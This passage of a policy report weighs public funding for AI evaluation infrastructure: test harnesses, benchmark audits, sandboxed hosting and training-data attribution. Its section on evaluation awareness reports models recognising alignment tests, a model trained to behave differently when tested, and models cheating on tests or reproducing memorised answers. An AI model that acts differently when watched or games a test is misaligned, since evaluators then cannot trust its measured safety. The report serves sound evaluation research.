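In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Both sets of scores came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that ran the test: the code by MMLU's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the version of lm-eval behind the leaderboard.

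| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (early 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

The largest model's score differed by 14.9 points, and Falcon-40B came last of the three under two programs and first under the other. The programs used slightly different prompts and different scoring methods. The original code checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability. HELM required the model to produce the right letter, so a model could also fail by writing something other than one of the four letters. The early lm-eval compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. EleutherAI's contributors later changed lm-eval to match the original code.

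No single format is fair to every model. On another multiple-choice test, ARC Challenge, Biderman and colleagues found that listing the lettered options in the prompt raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. A shared harness lets researchers name the version and configuration they used so that others can repeat the evaluation, but it doesn't remove this problem.

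Harnesses make at least as much difference to agents. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores higher if it uses fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories. These are the best scores for each harness, and they came at different levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level for both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

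OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted its oldest messages once the record got too long. The score rose to 38.3% when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

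ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Scores from one can't be meaningfully compared with scores from the other. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

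The right harness for a safety test depends on how the result will be used. Someone checking whether a model could carry out a dangerous task should use the most capable harness available, because a weak one could make the model look harmless. Someone comparing how often two models deceive users should test both with the same harness, then repeat the test with a different one to see whether the ranking holds.

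### A working harness can run a broken benchmark

In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests check each fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed.

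A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so slow progress near the top was weak evidence about the models' abilities. Other scores were too high because models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

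OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Some broken tasks were too easy because their tests missed incomplete fixes. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, that result includes passes on at least a third of the broken ones.

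OpenAI has an interest in these results because its models compete on both benchmarks. The first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too easy. But the examples are specific enough for outsiders to check, and the audits found faults that raised models' scores as well as faults that lowered them.

Both benchmarks measure programming, which is easier to check than alignment, and expert reviewers had already screened the first one. A test of whether an agent hides its intentions is likely to have at least as many faults. A harness will run a test and save a log even if the test is faulty, so validating the harness doesn't show that the benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. The log does make faults easier to find, because auditors can read the failed attempts.

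### Models that recognise tests

Alignment tests have a further problem if models know they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests and often understood their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of six models. In all six, a linear probe could tell test prompts from ordinary user prompts, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, though it could partly be a difference in style.

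Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not their output states that they are being tested. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, larger models are better at recognising tests, and one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

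An evaluator might refuse because a model can appear safer just by recognising more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it treats as real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. If its successor recognises 95% but is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%, although the successor behaves no better with real users.

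If hundreds of groups use a shared harness with the same standard instructions and tool names, and publish their logs, later models may learn from those logs what a test looks like. A good harness should therefore make these details easy to vary, and let researchers run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. If the model's behaviour changes, its score isn't a reliable guide to how it will behave in real use. Unchanged behaviour is only weak reassurance, because the model may still have noticed subtler signs.

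A harness that lets researchers adjust a model's activations is more useful for alignment than one that only sends prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Outsiders can make such adjustments only to models whose weights they have.

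### Secure isolation as a condition of funding

Misconfigured evaluations affected real organisations in 2026. A public funder should therefore not fund any test in which an agent can act until the applicant has shown that the agent can't reach outside systems. Applicants don't need to show this for multiple-choice tests, because the model only returns text.

Applicants should show this with more than a statement that the test runs in a sandbox. The environment should block outside connections unless someone has approved them individually. People who didn't build the environment should look for gaps in it before the first run, after every important change, and when a much more capable model becomes available. A named person should be able to stop a run at any hour, and the applicant should have a plan for warning anyone affected. The Institute's playbook recommends matching the containment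 to the risk of the work, which would keep the cost down for simple tests.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. An agent that finds no working internet connection may conclude that it is being tested. Developers can build imitation websites and email accounts inside the sealed environment, but making them convincing takes time. The grant should cover this work, because applicants who have to pay for it themselves may be tempted to open a real connection instead.

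### Reuse and commercial supply

Reuse is the strongest argument for funding a shared runner. Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI agents, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, built its evaluation platform on Inspect. Within the Institute, teams working on cyber security, chemical and biological risks, and models' internals use Inspect Evals. American officials also based their version of a cyber security test on the one in Inspect Evals.

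lm-eval reaches some of the same agendas by another route. It can test intermediate checkpoints, including Pythia's, and models whose activations researchers have altered, so it serves people who study training or interpretability. A funder should still do the count described earlier. The statements about Inspect Evals came from users whom the maintainers had asked for support, and an organisation that tests models for several purposes isn't necessarily working on several alignment agendas.

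The case for public need is weaker. AI companies already build harnesses for their own use, and OpenAI says that commercial developers tune theirs to each model. Researchers can already use two capable runners for free. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would provide an equally good runner half a year after the proposed one. Public funding for a runner with a six-year life would then add only about one year of use, by the earlier formula.

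The case for additionality is stronger for maintenance. Users told Arcadia that they couldn't always trust the tests in Inspect Evals and had to check them themselves, which duplicated work. Some tests crashed, while others gave wrong results without warning because a tool was badly set up or a model had cheated. Updates to other software could also change how a test worked without anyone noticing. Companies can fix these faults in their private copies but gain little from sharing the fixes.

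Robustness also depends on maintenance. lm-eval began with language models that complete text, and its developers have since added support for commercial services, images and reasoning models. One of its original methods, comparing the probabilities of possible answers, doesn't work on the many commercial models whose providers hide those probabilities. Inspect was designed for agents, so it fits current systems better. Benchmarks become outdated faster than either tool. On SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the benchmark may soon barely distinguish the best models from each other.

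### Using tests to train models

A company can use many benchmarks to train its models. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a reward, and an agent benchmark supplies both if a program can score the result. The company runs its model on the tasks thousands of times and uses the score as the reward. The more realistic and varied a public set of tasks is, the more useful it may be for building a more capable agent.

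Biderman and colleagues report a milder version of this on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Some developers trained models to match its question format, down to the separator characters in particular versions of lm-eval. This raised scores without improving the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. This case shows that people will train for a public test, but not how much public tests speed up frontier AI.

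The runner probably has little capabilities spillover. The two settings that tripled Sol's score were already standard in OpenAI's own products, so the company was ahead of the public harness. Realistic tasks with reliable automatic scoring are harder to copy than the runner. A funder should therefore estimate spillover for each set of tasks and ask whether companies already have something similar.

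Training a model on alignment tests can make it safer if it learns to be honest in general. But it may learn to be honest only in situations that resemble the tests, and the tests then can't reveal that it is dishonest elsewhere. So evaluators need some tasks that no developer has trained on.

Keeping those tasks private protects the measurement and gives some protection against spillover. The developers can publish a few examples and run the rest on a secure server. OpenAI also recommends protecting public datasets with passwords and including marker text that lets companies filter them out of training data. But private tasks are harder for outsiders to check, and both SWE-bench audits depended on reading the tasks closely, so a few independent reviewers should get full access to the tasks under an agreement not to share them.

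### What to fund

| Test | Runner | Benchmarks | Secure hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public need | Weak for a new one, strong for maintenance | Strong where companies have little reason to build the test | Strong for groups outside large companies |
| Reuse across agendas | Strong, but needs a proper count | Varies, and often narrow | Limited to research that tests agents |
| Robustness to paradigm change | Good with steady upkeep | Often poor | Good, if isolation improves as agents do |
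| Measurement validity | Settings can change the ranking | Each needs its own evidence | Depends on the test, and isolation may reveal it |
| Capabilities spillover | Low | Potentially high for realistic agent tasks | Low if the host controls access |

A government should help maintain an existing runner and commission a new one only if neither Inspect nor lm-eval can do what researchers need. Since the British government already backs Inspect, another government would probably add most by paying for engineers to work on it, in return for a say in its development. The £360,000 a year in Arcadia's budget is a reasonable starting point for funding a collection of tests, though the collection has more than doubled since then. It is better to pay to keep 50 important tests reliable than to pay for 200 that users have to check themselves.

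Funders should award separate competitive grants for benchmarks, requiring evidence that each benchmark is valid and setting a date to decide whether to replace it. Each grant should include money for an independent audit. In the second SWE-bench audit, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour and engineers were paid $100 an hour, the reviews would cost $143,000. AI agents can do some of the work, but in that audit they found fewer faults than the engineers did.

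Secure hosting most deserves new public money. The Institute says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds much of this infrastructure from scratch, and small academic groups may not be able to do it safely at all. Cloud companies can rent them machines, but someone still has to set up the isolation and test it. A shared host could do this once for many groups, keep private tasks out of training data, and give approved researchers access to models that companies won't release. It would also concentrate the risk, because one gap could expose every test running there. The funder should start with simple tests on weaker models, and admit more capable agents only after outside specialists have tried to break the isolation and failed.

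## Judging training-data attribution infrastructure

Researchers with a suite for retraining a model on different data still need to know which data to change. Training-data attribution is meant to identify that data by estimating how a behaviour, such as making threats, would change if developers removed certain documents and trained the model again. The documents that look most like threats may not be the ones that affect the behaviour. And if 10,000 documents teach the model the same thing, removing one changes almost nothing, although removing all of them might change a lot.

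An attribution service would keep a model and its training data online, let researchers specify a behaviour, and return a ranked list of the documents that contributed most to that behaviour. The main criterion for publicly funding such a service is whether the ranking is accurate.

### The influence function

Most methods avoid retraining by estimating the effect of giving a document very slightly less weight in training, then extrapolating to removing it. They make this estimate with influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

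Let *f* be some measure of a model's behaviour after training on *n* examples. If the developers removed example *z* and retrained, *f* would change by roughly

(1/*n*) × ∇*f*ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- ∇*f*, the gradient of the behaviour, lists how fast *f* rises as each of the model's weights rises.
- ∇*L*(*z*), the gradient of the example, lists the same thing for the model's error on *z*. Training reduces error, so *z* was pulling the weights in the opposite direction.
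- **H**, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error over all examples curves as the weights change. Its inverse, **H**⁻¹, converts the loss of *z*'s pull into a movement of the weights. Where the curve is steep, the other examples hold the weights firmly in place, and removing *z* moves them little.

In a simple example, a model has one weight, θ, and answers every question with θ. It learns from four examples with the correct answers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its error on each is the squared difference between θ and the correct answer. The average error is lowest when θ is 4. The behaviour *f* is the model's answer, so raising θ by 1 raises *f* by 1, and the gradient of *f* is 1. The gradient of the error on the last example is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, and the Hessian of the average error is 2. Removing the last example should therefore change the answer by ¼ × 1 × ½ × (−12) = −1.5.

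Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2, a change of −2. The estimate has the right sign but is 25% too small, because one example out of four is a lot to remove. With 1,000 examples, it would be only 0.1% too small.

The inverse in this example is just ½. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, one for each pairing of weights, which is far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods:

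- GradSim leaves out the Hessian and simply compares the two gradients.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients.
- K-FAC treats each layer of the model separately and builds its part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 281 trillion.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues became the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using a refinement called EK-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team found that the influence scores mostly reflected surface features of the text rather than its meaning.

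The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers usually stop earlier. Standard adjustments allow the formula to still give an answer, but Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that this answer no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. A better approximation of the Hessian might therefore not solve the problem.

### Matching text is not the same as finding causes

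Searching for text is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Ai2 that compares a model's answers with trillions of tokens of training data. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, the tool starts at each word of the answer and finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. It then discards any passage that lies within a longer one. For example, an answer about Celine Dion produces the match "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

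A text match shows that the model could have learned those words in training, but not that it would have answered differently without them, since the same fact may appear in thousands of other documents. Text search also misses sources that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code stopped OLMoTrace from finding the source of longer passages.

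In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call searching for text that supports an answer "corroborative" attribution, and estimating what shaped the model "contributive" attribution. OLMoTrace is good for corroboration. It can help researchers check whether a model memorised a passage or whether a benchmark's answers appear in its training data. A funder need only make sure that an applicant isn't presenting a text search as evidence of causation.

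### Checking predictions by retraining

The definition of a causal effect also supplies the test for it, which is to remove some data, retrain and see what happens. The standard version is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, credit it to a 2022 paper on predicting models from their data and to *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a faster attribution method. The score takes four steps:

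1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour, for example its error on a test question.
3. Predict each result without retraining, by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual results.

A score of 1 means that the method ranked the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

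Chance differences between training runs limit the score. If the random seed causes as much variation in the results as the choice of data does, even a method that predicted the effect of the data perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this limit by fixing every random choice, so they predict how one particular model would have turned out.

The LDS is also only an indirect test for alignment research, because it removes documents at random, while alignment researchers would remove the top-ranked documents or all documents on one theme. A method could score well on random removals and still mislead someone who relies on its top ten results, so a thorough test should include targeted removals too.

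### Accurate answers are expensive

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how a model's behaviour depends on the weight of each training example, without approximating the Hessian. It does this by working backwards through every step of the training run. This takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and researchers have to repeat it for every test question, so 500 questions would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

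In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of backward passes with a method called SPELL. One pass can compute a combination of the answers to many questions, and SPELL reconstructs the individual answers from a few well-chosen combinations. They tested it against 300 retrained models. The table gives the LDS after removing 1% of the data.

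| Experiment | Exact method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 | 0.25 (earlier methods) |
| Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.97 | No better than guessing (earlier methods) |
| Image classifier, 500 questions (Chen and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.34 (SPELL, 50 passes) |
| Fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model, 500 questions (Chen and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.39 (SPELL, 50 passes) |

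With 100 passes instead of 50, SPELL's score on the language model rose to 0.55. This is progress because the results show that near-perfect attribution is possible and that the remaining obstacle is partly compute. But both language model experiments attributed only fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining. Accuracy also falls as researchers remove more training data. The exact method's score on Chen and colleagues' image classifier dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% instead of 1%.

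### Errors in tests with known answers

Most attribution methods that are practical to run on many questions still make serious errors. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 did. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, a standard text search, did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

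Yu and colleagues found one reason for the failures. The usual measure of error produces almost no gradient for words the model already predicts confidently, which include the words that state any fact it has learned. If the model gives a word a 99% probability, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as under an alternative measure based on log-odds. When the researchers switched to the alternative and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Since such a simple change makes so much difference, the field is probably not ready to settle on one method for a service.

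Attribution to pretraining data is harder to test. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned the subjects of a fact together. They looked at questions that a model answered correctly only if it had seen those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences that attribution ranked highest were ones they had removed. For facts, the best figure was 35% or 26%, depending on the training text. For sentences like "The boy hurt himself", attribution reached 30%, while text search reached 100%.

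Some of these misses may not be errors. A model might learn about "himself" partly from sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee", which the attribution methods ranked highly. The experiment used only one random seed, so some of the differences between methods may be due to chance.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution with simpler methods on practical tasks and found that none was best overall. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. When the harmless examples included polite refusals of dangerous requests, a leading attribution method's score on an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.63 to 0.37, where 1 is perfect. The score of WildGuard, an ordinary classifier for harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. On tracing facts, attribution did better than BM25, a word-matching search method, once the researchers altered names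 so that matching words no longer helped.

### Tracing an unwanted trait to its source

Attribution could still be worth having in cases a classifier can't handle. One is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving bad career advice, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. All the training examples look harmful, so a classifier provides little basis for ranking them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examines which examples contribute most to the misalignment.

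Researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and had another AI judge its answers to 44 questions. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. The researchers then estimated each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the examples, and repeated the training with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
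|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random fifth | About 45% |
| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The fifth WildGuard rated most harmful | Little change |
| The fifth WildGuard rated least harmful | About 47% |

The ranking is informative, since the choice of which fifth of the examples to remove changed the result by nearly 15 points. But removing the most influential examples did not come close to fixing the model, because the remaining four-fifths had much the same effect. Rankings also worked best on the model that produced them, so a service would have to recalculate them for each model.

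Matlin and colleagues describe a similar result from a pretraining study by Coalson and colleagues. Removing the most influential tenth of the documents reduced toxic output by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. Instead of removing documents, the researchers then suppressed particular words during training, about 2% of the total. That cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Like Yu and colleagues' work, this suggests that a useful tool should identify passages within documents.

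Researchers on other agendas could also use attribution. In interpretability, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identifies internal features that control this kind of misbehaviour and links them to web documents about villains and domination. Researchers who study attacks on models could look for documents planted to corrupt a model, and those who study human feedback could look for the ratings that taught a model to flatter. These uses cover at least three of Open Philanthropy's five clusters, but most are still experiments or proposals.

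### Data selection is the main spillover

Training-data attribution helps alignment by ranking the documents that teach a model to misbehave. The same method can rank the documents that make a model better at mathematics, and a company can then train on more of those. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) was the first clear example of this second use for language models. It uses influence estimates to select fine-tuning data for a chosen skill.

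Independent tests have found modest gains at best. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples chosen by LESS, and it scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 on three benchmarks. Models fine-tuned on random examples averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6. LESS needed 11 times as much computing. For pretraining data, every method beat random selection, by about one point at most, and one of the best was a classifier that identifies educational text and needs little computing.

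Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to identify which properties make documents useful, then building low-compute filters that detect those properties in new data. They accept that their case fails if these filters can't beat existing ones for the same total compute. If they can, the spillover will be hard to contain, because a company could copy the filter without using the attribution service. Matlin and colleagues also warn that knowing which data produce which abilities could help someone poison a model's training data.

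The method used earlier for Olmo Hybrid gives a rough estimate of the spillover. Suppose better attribution lets companies train equally good models on 10% less data, and there is a 20% chance that the leading companies lack an equivalent. If their training efficiency otherwise doubles every year, the saving equals 1.8 months of efficiency gains. Assuming efficiency accounts for half of their progress, the expected spillover is 1.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 months, or about five days. If attribution halved the data they needed, the spillover would be 1.2 months. The spillover is therefore low partly because the methods are poor, so a funder that pays to improve them should expect it to rise.

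### Why attribution needs open data

Outsiders can't attribute a model's behaviour to training documents they have never seen. They also need the weights to calculate gradients, and MAGIC needs the training code and the order of the data because it retraces the whole training run. With only the finished weights of a model such as Llama, researchers can attribute behaviour only to examples they add themselves. Searching another large text collection may turn up documents similar to the real source, but removing them from that collection wouldn't show what the model learned from its own data.

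An attribution service would depend on open model suites such as Olmo and Pythia, and its results would apply to frontier models only to the extent that findings from those suites generalize. A company could run the same software on its own data, but outsiders would be unable to verify the results.

Changes in training methods could also make an attribution service obsolete. The influence formula assumes a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a model often learns from its own attempts at a task, so removing one early attempt would change all the later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is about the limits of attribution in this setting. As companies rely more on reinforcement learning, a service for pretraining data would explain less of what their models do.

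### Free software and repeated experiments

EleutherAI already maintains Bergson, a free library for training-data attribution that works with very large models and data sets. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes the library as including the first open versions of MAGIC and TrackStar. Sindlinger and colleagues used it, as did Paulo and colleagues. Paulo's team also works at EleutherAI, so only Sindlinger's study is evidence of outside demand. There is little need for another library, though a modest grant to maintain this one could be worthwhile.

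Retrained models are scarcer. Each team testing a new method has to train its own, on its own choice of model and data, which makes the results hard to compare. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports spending about 5,700 GPU-hours on validation by retraining, or $11,400 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats retraining from scratch as the true measure of influence, but uses it for only four test samples. DATE-LM shares some checkpoints to reduce these costs, but its main tests don't use the LDS, which needs hundreds of retrained models.

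A shared set of retrained models would serve every team that develops a method, and no single team has much reason to pay for one on a larger scale. Suppose the set would be useful for six years, and there is a 50% chance that someone else would provide an equally good one two years later. By the earlier formula, public money would add an expected four years of use.

### Fund the retrained models first

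| Test | Shared set of retrained models | Attribution service |
|---|---|---|
| Public need | Strong, as each team now trains its own | Weak while free software meets most current needs |
| Reuse across agendas | Mainly people who develop attribution methods at first | Promising, but with few proven users |
| Robustness to paradigm change | Fairly good, but new training methods need new sets | Poor, especially if reinforcement learning grows |
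| Measurement validity | Good, if the runs cover several seeds | Not yet shown for pretraining |
| Capabilities spillover | Low, as companies can afford their own | Higher if the service is accurate |

Before funding an attribution service, a government should pay for a set of retrained models to test whether any attribution method is good enough. The hypothetical budget below assumes $2 per GPU-hour and estimates the small model's cost by scaling from the 7-billion-parameter runs described in the previous sections.

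| Item | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for ten behaviours | 3,000 | $2 | $6,000 |
| Pretraining a 0.4-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens | 900 | $34 | $31,000 |
| Repeating the last tenth of a 7-billion-parameter run | 100 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Two engineers for three years | | | $1.5 million |
| Total | | | $1.9 million |

The 900 small runs would use three seeds for each of 300 subsets, to show how much of a behaviour depends on the data and how much on chance. The 100 larger runs can separate a good method from a bad one, but not two similar methods, because a correlation calculated from 100 models typically varies by about 0.1. About half the runs should remove documents on a chosen theme, such as stories about deceitful AI systems, and the rest should remove documents at random. The team should keep some results private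 so that developers can't tune their methods to them.

A method would justify a service if it met three conditions on the private results:

1. It predicts the effect of removing pretraining data with a correlation of at least 0.6, for alignment behaviours as well as for facts.
2. It beats text search and an ordinary classifier at choosing which documents to remove, for the same computing cost.
3. It finds planted documents with a false alarm rate low enough for researchers to check its results by hand.

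The figure of 0.6 is a judgement, and a funder could reasonably choose another, but it should do so before the first results arrive.

Testing first also saves money. If a service would cost $19.5 million, like the hosted service budgeted earlier, and there is a 40% chance that some method passes within three years, the expected cost of testing first is $1.9 million plus 40% of $19.5 million, or $9.7 million, about half the cost of building the service now. Testing would delay the service by up to three years if a method passes, but researchers can run Bergson on their own machines in the meantime.

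If a service goes ahead, it should show the results of several methods side by side. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The service should also let researchers test its rankings, which are only predictions, by retraining a small model without the documents it names.

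## Combining the tests into a funding decision

A government with one budget may have to compare funding a family of models with paying three software engineers. Most proposals do well on some of the five tests and badly on others, so the funder needs a rule for combining the results. It can treat a test as a gate that every proposal must pass, or as a score that can make up for weakness on another test. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, suggests absolute minimums when strength on one criterion shouldn't make up for weakness on another.

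### Gates and scores

Additionality works best as a pass/fail test, because public money adds nothing if someone else would provide the tool just as soon, however good the tool is. But additionality is a matter of degree and depends on a probability nobody can observe, so a strict threshold could reject a good tool over a small difference in a rough estimate. The funder can set a low threshold, for example by requiring that funding add at least a quarter of the tool's useful life to the time it is available. A new test runner that adds one year out of six would fail, while a set of retrained models that adds four would pass. The funder should keep the estimate to use when comparing costs.

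Funders should require a minimum level of validity, because wider use of a tool that measures incorrectly only spreads its errors. But a demanding minimum would exclude new tools and tests for properties that are hard to observe. Repeat runs and a few test cases with deliberately planted properties are enough to meet the minimum, and stronger evidence can earn a higher score.

Reuse and robustness are better as scores than as gates. A gate on reuse would exclude tools with only one group of users, which arguably aren't infrastructure, but it would also shut out new tools and neglected agendas. A gate on robustness would reject cheap tools that are worth their price even if they last only a year, though it might appeal to someone who expects a change of paradigm soon.

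Spillover can be a pass/fail gate or one score among others. The choice depends on *w*, the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for one month of faster capabilities. If a tool does net harm even at the lowest *w* in the funder's range, the funder should reject it. If it does net good even at the highest, its spillover can be scored alongside the other criteria. For anything in between, the funder can ask for restricted release or a narrower scope and repeat the calculation. Funders need both methods because scores alone could let wide reuse outweigh irreversible harm, while a gate alone would give a tool with almost no spillover no credit over one that barely passed.

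### Adding and multiplying

Suppose reviewers rate two tools from 1 to 5 on the four tests of merit, with higher ratings always better.

| | Reuse | Robustness | Validity | Low spillover | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 100 |
| Tool B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 144 |

Tool A wins if the funder adds the ratings, and tool B wins if it multiplies them. Adding assumes that a point gained on one test always makes up for a point lost on another, so tool A's four-point lead across the other three tests outweighs its three-point deficit on validity. Multiplying assumes that the ratios between ratings matter rather than the point differences. Tool B's validity rating is four times tool A's, which outweighs tool A's lead on the other three tests, where its ratings multiply to only 2.8 times tool B's.

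The United Nations faced this choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In 2010 it replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, which ranks countries in the same order as multiplying the three scores would. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (DRI), defends the change on the grounds that an improvement should count for more where a country has less. DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) reports that, on the same data, the new rule considerably lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

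In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) objected to the trade-offs that multiplying produced. Zimbabwe's average income was so low that an extra 52 cents per person per year would have raised its index even if life expectancy fell by a year. In the richest countries, a year of life expectancy counted as much as about $9,000 of average annual income. Multiplying tool ratings can produce similar trade-offs. If tool A lost two points on reuse and gained one on validity, its product would rise from 100 to 120. A funder that wouldn't welcome that trade-off shouldn't multiply the ratings.

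The result of multiplying also depends on where the scale starts. If reviewers rated from 4 to 8 instead of 1 to 5, every rating would rise by three. Tool A's product would then be 1,792 and tool B's 1,764, so tool A would win even though neither tool had changed. The sums would still differ by one point. Multiplying therefore makes sense only on a scale where zero means no value at all, and opinions expressed as numbers seldom meet that condition.

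According to the Government Analysis Function, adding scores is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria is the same whatever the level of a third. If a reviewer answers "it depends" when asked about a trade-off, this condition may not hold. Here the value of reuse does depend on validity, because wide use is helpful if a tool is accurate but harmful if it is misleading.

A validity gate removes the worst of these cases. With a minimum rating of 2, tool A is excluded before the ranking, and tool B wins under both rules. A sensible procedure is to apply the gates, rank the tools by the sum of their remaining ratings, and check that ranking against one based on the product. If the two rankings differ, the reviewers should recheck the lowest ratings.

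### The candidates compared

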